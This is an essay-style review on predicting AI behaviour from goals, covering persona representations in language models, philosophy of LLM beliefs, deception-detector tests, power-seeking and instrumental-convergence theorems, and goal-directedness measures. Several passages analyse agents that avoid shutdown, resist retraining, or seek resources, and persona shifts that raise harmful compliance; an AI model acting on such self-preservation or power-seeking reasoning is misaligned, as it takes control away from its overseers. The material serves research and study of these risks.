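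The researchers could change which character appeared by artificially shifting the model's activity along the axis. Normally, when they told Qwen that it was a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After a shift away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Shifting models trained only to predict text towards the Assistant end made them more likely to describe themselves as people in supportive jobs, such as therapists and consultants. Later training therefore seems to have drawn the Assistant mostly from human characters that were already in the model.

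Ordinary conversation can move the model too. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 exchanges per conversation. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. The character therefore seems to depend much more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before.

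In a further test, each model first answered an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles and was then asked for help with something harmful. Models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to comply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The particular character also matters, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

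These results are good evidence that the models represent characters internally and that these representations affect behaviour. But all three models date from 2024 or 2025, and differences between characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal activity across ordinary chats. Developers may also be able to make one character much more stable. When Lu and colleagues kept the activity from dropping below the level typical of the Assistant, harmful responses to prompts that cast the model as a villain fell by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

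### The weights, the conversation or the character

If one model can play many characters, anyone asking what "it" wants has to specify what "it" refers to. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) lists several candidates that David Chalmers considers in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). One is the model, meaning the set of weights that every copy shares. Another is the hardware that runs it, though a company may move a conversation from one machine to another, and each machine may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers also considers "virtual instances" of the model, which can be spread over several machines, and threads, which follow a single conversation wherever it is processed.

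Chalmers favours virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. He says they have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning that we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not the beliefs are real. Dennett would presumably have dropped the "quasi", since his definition of a believer requires only that its behaviour can be interpreted this way. Congdon thinks philosophers will eventually have to decide whether these are actual beliefs, and regards the search for their physical location as fruitless.

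The choice of candidate matters a great deal for forecasting, though. Suppose one user tells an assistant that a meeting is on Tuesday, and another tells it that the same meeting is on Thursday. If we attribute beliefs to the weights, we get a contradiction or no belief at all, whereas if we attribute them to conversations, each has a clear belief that predicts what the assistant will write in the calendar. Conversations might still share values. If developers have trained the same honest character into every conversation, we can predict from one what another will do, even though the two share no memories.

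Jonathan Birch has argued that characters are only projections in the user's mind, because several running copies of a model may contribute to one conversation, so no continuing entity exists that could have a mind. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him. Whoever is right, splitting the work between copies makes little difference to predicting behaviour, since each copy has the same weights and receives the same text. Switching to a different model halfway through would make a difference.

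A commenter signing as Simon on the pauldfr Substack suggests that the talk of role play comes from a mistake. People look for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the whole model, and when they can't find one, they conclude that the model is only acting. He would instead assign beliefs and desires to separate agents, roughly one for each conversation. This is a fair objection to the claim that nothing in the system has goals, but it also makes a single utility function for the model less likely, because different conversations could contain agents with different goals. On this view, a researcher who asks a model a thousand questions in separate conversations is surveying a thousand short-lived agents. Their answers might fit one ranking, as the answers of a thousand similar people might, but they might not.

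### Whether language models have beliefs at all

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some systems built from language models have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident is a program that stores its observations, goals and plans as sentences, and uses a language model to decide what to do next. One resident was given the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She went round the town inviting people, asked what they would like to do at the party, and changed the plans accordingly.

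This is a clear case of desire on Dennett's theory, because it would be hard to make sense of all those conversations without mentioning the party. It is also a clear case on theories that define a desire as a disposition to bring something about. Theories that require conscious experience are the exception, such as the view that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could recognise beliefs and desires in visiting aliens without first finding out whether they were conscious.

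The Smallville resident also has an internal objective that anyone can read, which researchers have trouble finding in a language model. It is a sentence in her file that the program uses to choose her actions, so reading the file is a good way to predict what she will do until someone edits it. Anyone with access to the file could replace the party with a funeral, and the same language model would then plan the funeral.

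In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List worries that Dennett's definition makes agency depend too much on the observer. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to treat a system as an agent. He argues that we do for people, even though they consist of mindless cells, because the usual explanations in law, economics and history depend on treating people as agents who make choices. He thinks the same test should apply to AI systems, and he doesn't think a system fails it just because it runs on a computer.

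Others think this language misleads us. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions. If they are right, a model that writes "I would rather save the forest" hasn't stated a preference. But a forecaster only needs to predict what the model will do, and the sentence could still help predict that it will choose the forest when it has money to spend.

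In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call those who attribute minds to language models inflationists and those who deny that the models have minds deflationists, and they criticise the deflationists' debunking arguments. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them, a question that experiments can help to answer. They found the evidence from games suggestive but not decisive.

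### Prompts that change what a model seems to believe

Stability is hard to test because the test can change how the system behaves. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, met this problem at Google DeepMind while looking for clear examples of models lying. Researchers often give a model a scenario in which it would have a reason to lie, then check whether it contradicts something it said elsewhere. But the model may take the scenario as a cue to play a part.

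In one such prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that there had been one and described its own ramrod-straight posture and unflinching eyes, as though it were writing a novel. When the researchers followed prompts like this by telling the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

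Smith and colleagues got a different result when they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. It kept this identity under ordinary questioning and gave it up only after strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, the model was being honest when it called itself Qwen, although it would have called itself Gemini in another conversation.

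This makes Dennett's method harder to apply. We can usually infer animals' beliefs from their actions because we know that they want food and safety. Smith and colleagues point out that we are often unsure about both the beliefs and the desires of language models. Even comparing what a model says with what it does is difficult in a chat, because it only produces text. They suggest that agents which write code or use other tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their words.

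### Predictions that separate the views

An AI agent that rents computing power for a company has to trade money against speed. If it has one utility function over money and time and pays $40 to save an hour on Monday, it should pay about the same on Tuesday, as long as the budget and deadlines haven't changed. The wording of the request shouldn't matter unless it contains new information.

If the agent has many drives, the price it will pay will depend on what is in front of it. A red warning about a deadline might make it pay $80, even if it already knew about the deadline. We'd expect most of its other choices to stay the same, and we might trace the effect to training tasks in which such warnings came just before a reward. If the agent plays characters, a message that treats it as the reckless founder of a start-up might also raise the price to $80. But it would probably take more risks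 elsewhere too, and perhaps become less frank about its mistakes, because these traits go together in the kind of person it is portraying. We could test for this by checking whether several unrelated choices change together.

As with Shah's construction, one could always fit a single utility function to the choices by counting the warning or the founder as part of the outcome, but only after seeing those choices.

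For language models, the evidence so far favours characters over separate drives. Training on insecure code changed behaviour far outside coding, and a shift along the Assistant axis changed both who the models claimed to be and how often they gave harmful answers. The agent that chased pictures of keys is a better example of a drive. A single system could have both, since developers increasingly take a model that already plays characters and train it with reinforcement learning on long tasks. A simple utility function might still predict such a system well while it stays in one character with settled priorities. Its predictions would be least reliable in a conversation that draws out a different character, and Lu and colleagues found that a single message can be enough to do that.

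## How much consistency a prediction from goals requires

Many predictions from an agent's goals require much less consistency than a single utility function does, so people who disagree about whether the agent has one can still agree on most of what it will do next. A prediction requires more consistency the further it is from what anyone has already observed.

Predicting a single choice in a familiar setting requires the least consistency. If an opponent attacks a chess program's queen, we expect the program to save it. For this prediction to hold, the program only has to detect the threat and be playing to win at that moment, and it doesn't need to have the same goal tomorrow.

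Suppose instead that a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that keeps crashing, and we predict that the program will be running by evening. For that prediction to hold, the agent has to keep the same goal all afternoon, and its later edits mustn't undo its earlier ones. Its preferences about everything else could still be circular.

Predicting behaviour in a new setting also requires the agent to keep pursuing the goal that explained its old behaviour. The CoinRun agent reliably ran right in every training level, but the prediction that it would seek the coin failed once the coin was moved. A new setting may also force an agent to choose between things it has never had to trade off, so the prediction may depend on the agent having a ranking that nobody has tested.

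Predictions over long periods require the most consistency. Suppose a firm puts an agent in charge of a warehouse and forecasts that the agent will still be keeping costs down in ten years. By then, developers will have retrained the agent, its stored notes will have piled up, and it may have written instructions for its successors. The goal has to stay the same through all of this, or change in a way the firm can foresee.

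### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Individual chess moves are hard to predict even when humans are playing. *predicting chess and horses* (2019) analyses positions where at least ten moves were within a quarter of a pawn of the best one. Evenly matched players chose the best move 17.76% of the time, and about a quarter of the time they chose a move outside the top ten. A statistical model that always predicted the most likely move was right less than 18% of the time.

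We cannalways predict the moves of a chess program much stronger than us. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who always knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by copying it. Yet the stronger we think a program is, the more confident we are that it will win. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. An amateur who predicts moves by guessing the best one would make the same guess for either player in any given position, so believing that Kasparov is stronger changes only the amateur's prediction of who will win.

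This works because many sequences of moves lead to a win, and a strong program keeps steering towards one of them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that people could predict the consequences of Deep Blue's moves because they knew which positions it ranked highly. Like Dennett's coarse predictions, the forecast leaves out the details. It can hold even if the program chooses different moves in the same position, as long as they are all good enough.

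But we do need to know the objective, and it has to stay the same throughout the game. Suppose the program flipped a coin before each move to decide whether to try to win or lose. It could search as deeply as before, but we would have no idea who would win.

### Seeking resources whatever the goal

We often won't know an advanced agent's final goal, but Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that we can still predict some of what it will do. Omohundro expected AI systems to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom gave a similar list, adding better technology, and used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. For example, an agent that only wants to calculate digits of π would benefit from more computers and would have to stop if someone switched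 it off. Bostrom also held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't rely on a clever agent to share our goals.

This prediction depends on the utility model more than any other in the debate. It concerns new settings and long periods, and because we don't know the agent's goal, it relies on strong assumptions about the form of that goal.

Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and then pick A, B or C. We don't know what it wants, so we draw the utilities of the four outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility. Shutting down is best only if S is highest, which happens one time in four, so staying on is best three times in four. With n outcomes available after staying on, the probability that staying on is best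 is n/(n + 1), or 99% for 99 outcomes.

Now suppose the agent cares only about its first action. We draw one random utility for shutting down and one for staying on, and each is equally likely to be higher. The probability that the agent prefers staying on therefore falls to one half, however many outcomes staying on would make available. Shah's twitching robot, which had no reason to protect its motors, had a utility function of this kind.

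Something like the first case happens in real chess programs. A program that gives every position a random score still plays better the further ahead it searches. Branches with more positions are more likely to contain an extreme score, so the program tends to choose moves that leave its pieces more mobile.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general version of the example. In its model, the agent's actions move it between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. The power of a state is defined as how well a perfect agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, because that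 is the average of the higher of two such numbers.

They also wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing a distribution, so they took any reward function and considered every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose a first action can lead to everything a second action can, apart from a change of labels, and also to something more. Under certain conditions on how the states connect, most reassignments then favour the first action, or at least no majority favours the second. They showed that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the best policy tends to avoid shutdown in this sense whenever several other lasting states are available. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most look nothing like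 the game's score.

The proof assumes that the agent acts perfectly and observes everything, and that its environment is finite and has the right symmetries. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks don't meet these conditions. They conjectured but did not prove that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. They also noted that developers don't choose reward functions at random.

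*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of perfect play. Its results cover many procedures that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, including any that choose by expected utility, so the predicted tendency to seek power depends much less on how well the agent plays. But the theorems are still about how many possible targets lead to power-seeking, and a forecast also requires knowing which targets training is likely to produce. Turner later argued that reward usually doesn't become a trained agent's goal, which makes it harder to get from a count of reward functions to a forecast.

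### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful without being worth the trouble of getting. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he'd rather keep the time it would take.

Gallow also calculated what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do. He assumed that the utilities of different outcomes are independent and distributed symmetrically around the same average. Under these assumptions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either act in any one-off choice between two. In the example above, the agent has a three-in-four chance of preferring to stay on only because it chooses again afterwards. If chance instead picked A, B or C with equal probability, the agent would compare S with the average of the three, and under Gallow's assumptions it would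 be equally likely to prefer staying on or S.

Gallow did find three general biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's current desires, and towards having more choices later. Keeping one's desires is on Bostrom's list, but Gallow found no bias towards anything else on it. A bias towards having more choices later differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same two options again if it survives. Randomly chosen desires will more often favour playing, other things being equal, because that leads to more choices. The example is contrived, since an agent that stays alive usually gets to choose again, but it shows that we have to know which choices an agent faces before predicting that it will protect itself. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of humans would give an agent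 more choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how strongly agents will want power. He says he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A prediction of catastrophe requires agents that want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that states can seek power without obliterating all their rivals. A theorem about which option is more often best can't settle how strongly agents will want power, because it doesn't show how much an agent would give up for that option.

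Thorstad's objection to the counting itself is more serious. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are three outcomes outside it, the method in our example implies that staying out is best only 3% of the time. We could avoid this result by assuming that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between 97 ways of counting sheep, but that relies on a judgement about what the agent cares about, and we could make other such judgements about the outcomes of staying on.

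He also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us much about that agent. We could rearrange the values of someone who would help an old lady across the street to get the values of a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more criminal rearrangements without making this person any more likely to be a criminal. This is a good reason to study what training produces instead of counting possible goals. It offers less reassurance, because training can also produce goals that developers didn't intend.

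### Where power still predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the prediction. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utilities for final outcomes stay fixed, although he doubts that money pumps justify the first assumption. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. If one option keeps open all the lotteries that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

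Real options rarely line up so neatly, since most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which one an agent with unknown goals is likelier to choose. With four possible outcomes, his proof compares these powers:

- Veto: the agent rules out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely.
- Boost: the agent raises one outcome's chance to 1/2, and the other three get 1/6 each.

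An agent that is happy with anything except one terrible outcome prefers the veto. If the terrible outcome has utility 0 and the others 1, the veto gives an expected utility of 1 and the boost only 5/6. An agent that cares about just one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. To predict the choice, we have to know which sort of agent is more likely.

This matters less if an agent has a good chance of almost absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most maximisers would want such power unless the alternative was already very good or the attempt would set back their goals too much. He expects the general argument to predict much less in a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things worth having. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's.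 For example, if everyone in a group of friends would go along with any suggestion about dinner, each of them has complete control over dinner.

### If goals are incomplete, changeable or local

The example with S, A, B and C assumed that the agent could compare shutdown with everything else. If it has no preference between S and any of the others, its preferences give it no reason to give up anything to stay on. Its choice might depend on habit or on how someone presents the options.

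The prediction is also weaker if the agent's goals can change. Suppose the agent expects that, if it stays on, developers will retrain it before it picks A, B or C, giving it new goals unrelated to its present ones. By its present goals, the later choice is as good as random, so the agent is comparing S with the average of the three. Under Gallow's assumptions, the probability that it prefers to stay on then drops from three in four to one in two.

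An agent that could prevent the retraining might do so. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent can keep its desires and choose between two prizes, or accept new desires that will make it take the first prize. Because the agent may also care whether its desires change, there are three possible results, two of which require keeping its desires. If we draw the utilities of the three results as before, the agent keeps its desires two times in three.

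Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. They may be right about rationality, but an agent that scores future outcomes by its present utility function would still tend to resist changes to its goals. A language model that takes on a new character whenever the conversation calls for one may not score outcomes this way.

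If an agent's goals are local, part of the prediction still holds. Suppose the coding agent from earlier knows that someone will switch it off before it finishes the repair. If it cares about finishing and nothing matters more to it, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if it will have a different goal tomorrow. It might also take extra computing power to finish sooner. But collecting resources takes time, and Gallow points out that an agent whose only goal is to deliver milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard them. Anyone who predicts that the coding agent will spend years accumulating servers has to explain why it would still want them once the program runs.

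## Testing from behaviour whether a system is pursuing a goal

Predictions like these depend on attributing the right goal, and often the only evidence about a system's goal is its past behaviour. Several researchers have tried to turn Dennett's stance into a calculation of how strongly a record of behaviour supports a goal. These calculations give sensible answers in small examples, but each relies on assumptions about which goals, beliefs and mistakes are possible. Without some assumptions of this kind, behaviour fits far too many goals.

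### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compared two ways of describing a system. Described as a device, the system follows a table that gives an output, or a probability for each output, for every kind of input. Described as an agent, it has a goal and usually picks the action that best serves it. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, since anyone who says it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well just by reacting to the board, without looking ahead, but it is easier to describe as an agent because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

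The test is how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description. If agent and device seem equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over all the agents or devices the observer considers possible, weighted by how plausible each one seemed beforehand.

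Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle could move up, down, left or right, and the experimenter chose its path. Each possible agent knew the map, wanted one of the balloons, and took a best step towards it except for an unknown share of mistakes. Each possible device's move depended only on its last move and the square in front of it. Four possible last moves and six kinds of square give 24 situations, and there are more than 10¹⁴ tables that assign one move to each situation.

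As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right, each the single best step towards the red balloon. The other balloons fit the path so badly that we can ignore them.

The observer treats every error rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that an agent seeking the red balloon starts with a best step is therefore 1/2. After one good step, the observer expects another with probability 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. These multiply to 1/11. Red is only one of four equally likely goals, so:

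P(behaviour | agent) = 1/4 × 1/11 ≈ 0.0227

For the device, suppose all ten steps happen in the same situation. The observer doesn't know which move the device favours, so the first step to the right has a probability of 1/4. The next has 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. Multiplying these gives:

P(behaviour | device) = 3! × 10! ÷ 13! = 1/286 ≈ 0.0035

The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 0.0227 ÷ (0.0227 + 0.0035), or about 0.87. The agent description does better because we can use the red balloon's position to predict the triangle's direction from the start, whereas we have to learn the device's habit from its moves.

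The same ten steps can give a very different probability of agency if we allow different goals or devices. With 26 balloons instead of four, the agent description gets 1/26 × 1/11 = 1/286, the same as the device description, so the probability of agency is one half. If we keep the four balloons but consider only four devices, each of which always moves in one fixed direction, the device description gets 1/4 and the probability of agency drops to about 0.08.

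### What the gridworld test found

On the full version of the test, the results mostly matched what people would say about the paths:

| Path | Better description | How many times more probable it made the path |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 900 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | About 100,000 |
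| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 |

The clumsy route was stronger evidence of agency than the direct one because it led to a balloon that was hard to reach, and a long series of mostly good steps is unlikely without a goal. The random path shows that the probabilities are only relative, since one description had to receive the higher probability even though neither predicted the path well.

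In another path, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching the first. Describing the triangle as an agent with one fixed goal explained this path worse than describing it as a device. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the agent to change its goal, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) after step t, and the agent description explained the path far better than the device description. Each change of goal makes a path less probable, so allowing changes helps the agent description only if they are rare. A system can therefore pass the test without having one stable goal.

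A standard way to avoid choosing the goals and devices by hand is to allow every possible computer program and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. But we can turn any agent into a device by writing a planning routine into the device's program, and this adds the same number of bits however complicated the behaviour is. The agent description can therefore never be favoured by more than a fixed margin. Orseau and colleagues considered penalising slow programs too, which counts against devices that plan. The agent description isn't penalised for its planning time, though, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggested compensating by counting the length of the agent's goal twice. That may be a reasonable correction, but someone still has to choose its size.

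### Scoring how well a goal predicts choices

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives systems a score instead of sorting them into agents and devices. The score measures how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

A goal doesn't specify how an imperfect agent will behave, so a test for goals needs a rule for predicting behaviour from them. For each level of success an agent could have, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids building in further assumptions. It then selects the level that best predicts the actual system. The resulting measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

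In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is therefore an 80% chance of going towards the cheese. This prediction gives the mouse's actual choice an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

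A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went away from it would get the same score, because its choices depend on the cheese just as much. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the second mouse a negative score instead.

They also tested the score in a grid where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, and wind sometimes blows it off course. They widened the goal from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The policy's score for the goal it was pursuing fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more kinds of behaviour reach a wide goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. They then used a neural network to find the utility function that fitted best, and the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest part of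 the goal, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one did. Even perfect pursuit of one goal can therefore look like pursuit of a narrower goal.

The score also can't always separate ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. So an agent working towards a result next week will score at least as high for the state it must reach tomorrow to get there. This helps to detect long-term goals from short records of behaviour. But a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't establish whether the agent would still want that state if it stopped being useful.

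Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to score. If they choose the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's utility function fits any behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it writes. If researchers leave out the outcome the system is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also covers only the conditions in which they ran the system. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, reaching the coin and reaching the end wall would have scored about the same.

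### A classifier for goal-directed policies

These calculations become impractical for large systems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) looked for a measure that takes less computation and doesn't require identifying the goal. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of arriving at it by picking a reward function at random and finding a nearly optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of arriving at it by picking a policy at random.

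To estimate this, they generated 10,000 small decision problems, each with ten states and four actions. They solved half of them, gave random policies to the rest, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The best clue that a policy was goal-directed was that it avoided actions that left it in the same state, and the next best was that it kept more states within reach. Both fit the theorems by Turner and colleagues on power-seeking. But the classifier could mistake an agent whose goal was to stay where it was for an aimless one, because few randomly chosen rewards favour staying.

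Xu and Rivera extended the method to Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, grading some copies on every token and others on only one or ten random tokens per text, as a rough equivalent of frequent and rare rewards. A classifier that examined the copies' internal activity could tell them apart, and it put them in the right order even when they had trained on a different set of problems. This is good evidence that the way a model is trained leaves recognisable traces inside it, but weak evidence about goals, because a model graded on one random token isn't obviously more goal-directed than one graded on every token.

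### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it isn't trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by measuring a model's abilities on short tasks and then checking whether it used them in a longer one. Their measure is:

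goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate task, the model only had to estimate a block's height. The researchers used its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully when building. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model has then achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

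All eight models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to build two towers of equal height. It measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built the towers without taking them, and the result was a worse pair than it could have built. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully.

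Goal-directedness in this sense was different from skill. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building an arrangement that the researchers specified, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four of the main tasks, so the measure seems to reflect a fairly stable property of each model. Encouragement had a limited effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

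Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep answers short and finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing the tower half-heartedly or consistently trading it off against brevity, and the scores don't distinguish the two. The scores also rest on the assumption that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. The models tested all date from early 2025 or before, so current agents may score very differently.

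High scores are ambiguous too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with other aims may do what people want when doing so serves those aims.

### Strange beliefs can justify any behaviour

The agents in the gridworld knew the map, and the mouse could tell where the cheese was. If we don't know what a system believes, we can infer much less about its goals from its behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) studies the case where an observer can attribute any beliefs to the system.

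One test pairs the system with an imagined world, which needn't resemble the real one. This world responds to the system's actions and may produce a "success" at any step, though the system never finds out whether it has succeeded. How the world works represents the system's beliefs, and success represents its goal. Attributing these beliefs and this goal to the system is permissible if no other behaviour would have a better chance of at least one success in the imagined world.

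Every system has at least one permissible attribution. A companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves a stronger result for deterministic systems, which is that for each one there is a world where its behaviour is the only optimal behaviour. One such world offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the system does exactly what it in fact does, and makes success impossible after a single different action. The chance that the real system fails n times in a row is (1/4)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the system is certain to succeed eventually. A system that was bound to act differently at the third step would get only three chances and would fail with probability 1/64.

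No imagined world can make a system that acts partly at random the only one that performs best, because at least one deterministic system would always do as well. We can still imagine a world where success is impossible. Every behaviour is equally good in that world, so attributing a goal to the system is permissible but completely uninformative.

The construction resembles Shah's, except that it explains behaviour mainly by the system's beliefs. If a robot vacuum cleaner drives in circles, we could explain this by saying that it wants a clean floor and believes that leaving the circle would make the floor dirty for ever. So requiring sensible goals doesn't rule out such explanations if we allow absurd beliefs.

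McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. It refutes the idea that agents are a special class of systems whose behaviour can't be explained any other way. But the gridworld test can still work, because an observer who compares how well descriptions predict behaviour can give absurd worlds little or no weight. McGregor and colleagues agree that some attributions must be more useful than others, but say their framework can't yet rank them.

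Even sensible attributions can mix up beliefs and goals. Suppose a woman wants her friend to receive at least one copy of a letter. She posts one and thinks there is a 90% chance that it has arrived, but she can't check. Posting another copy matters only if the first was lost, so she should act as if it was. An observer might wrongly conclude that she believes the letter is lost. McGregor and colleagues proved more generally that if a system was behaving optimally before making an observation, we can always treat it as correctly updating its beliefs on that observation, provided we also treat it as assuming that it hasn't succeeded yet.

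A behavioural test for whether a system is pursuing a goal can fail if the system has limited memory. In a well-known puzzle, a driver has to leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he leaves at each exit with probability p, he succeeds with probability (1 − p) × p, which is highest when p is one half, so the best he can do is toss a coin at each exit. To an observer who doesn't know about his memory, he would seem not to care where he was going.

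### Goals and mistakes can stand in for each other

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that we can just as freely explain the same behaviour with different goals by assuming different mistakes. They divided an account of a system into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into behaviour. A planner can pursue the goals perfectly, pursue them badly or even act against them.

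Stich gives the example of a man who is allergic to chocolate but eats it anyway. He may care more about the taste than about avoiding a week of hives, and be choosing well. He may care more about avoiding the hives, but choose badly whenever there is chocolate in front of him. Or he may hate everything about chocolate and always do the opposite of what he wants. All three explanations predict that he eats the chocolate, so watching him eat it doesn't show which one is right.

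Armstrong and Mindermann showed that for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any goal. The proof is easy if we place no limits on planners, because we can choose one that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour we observed.

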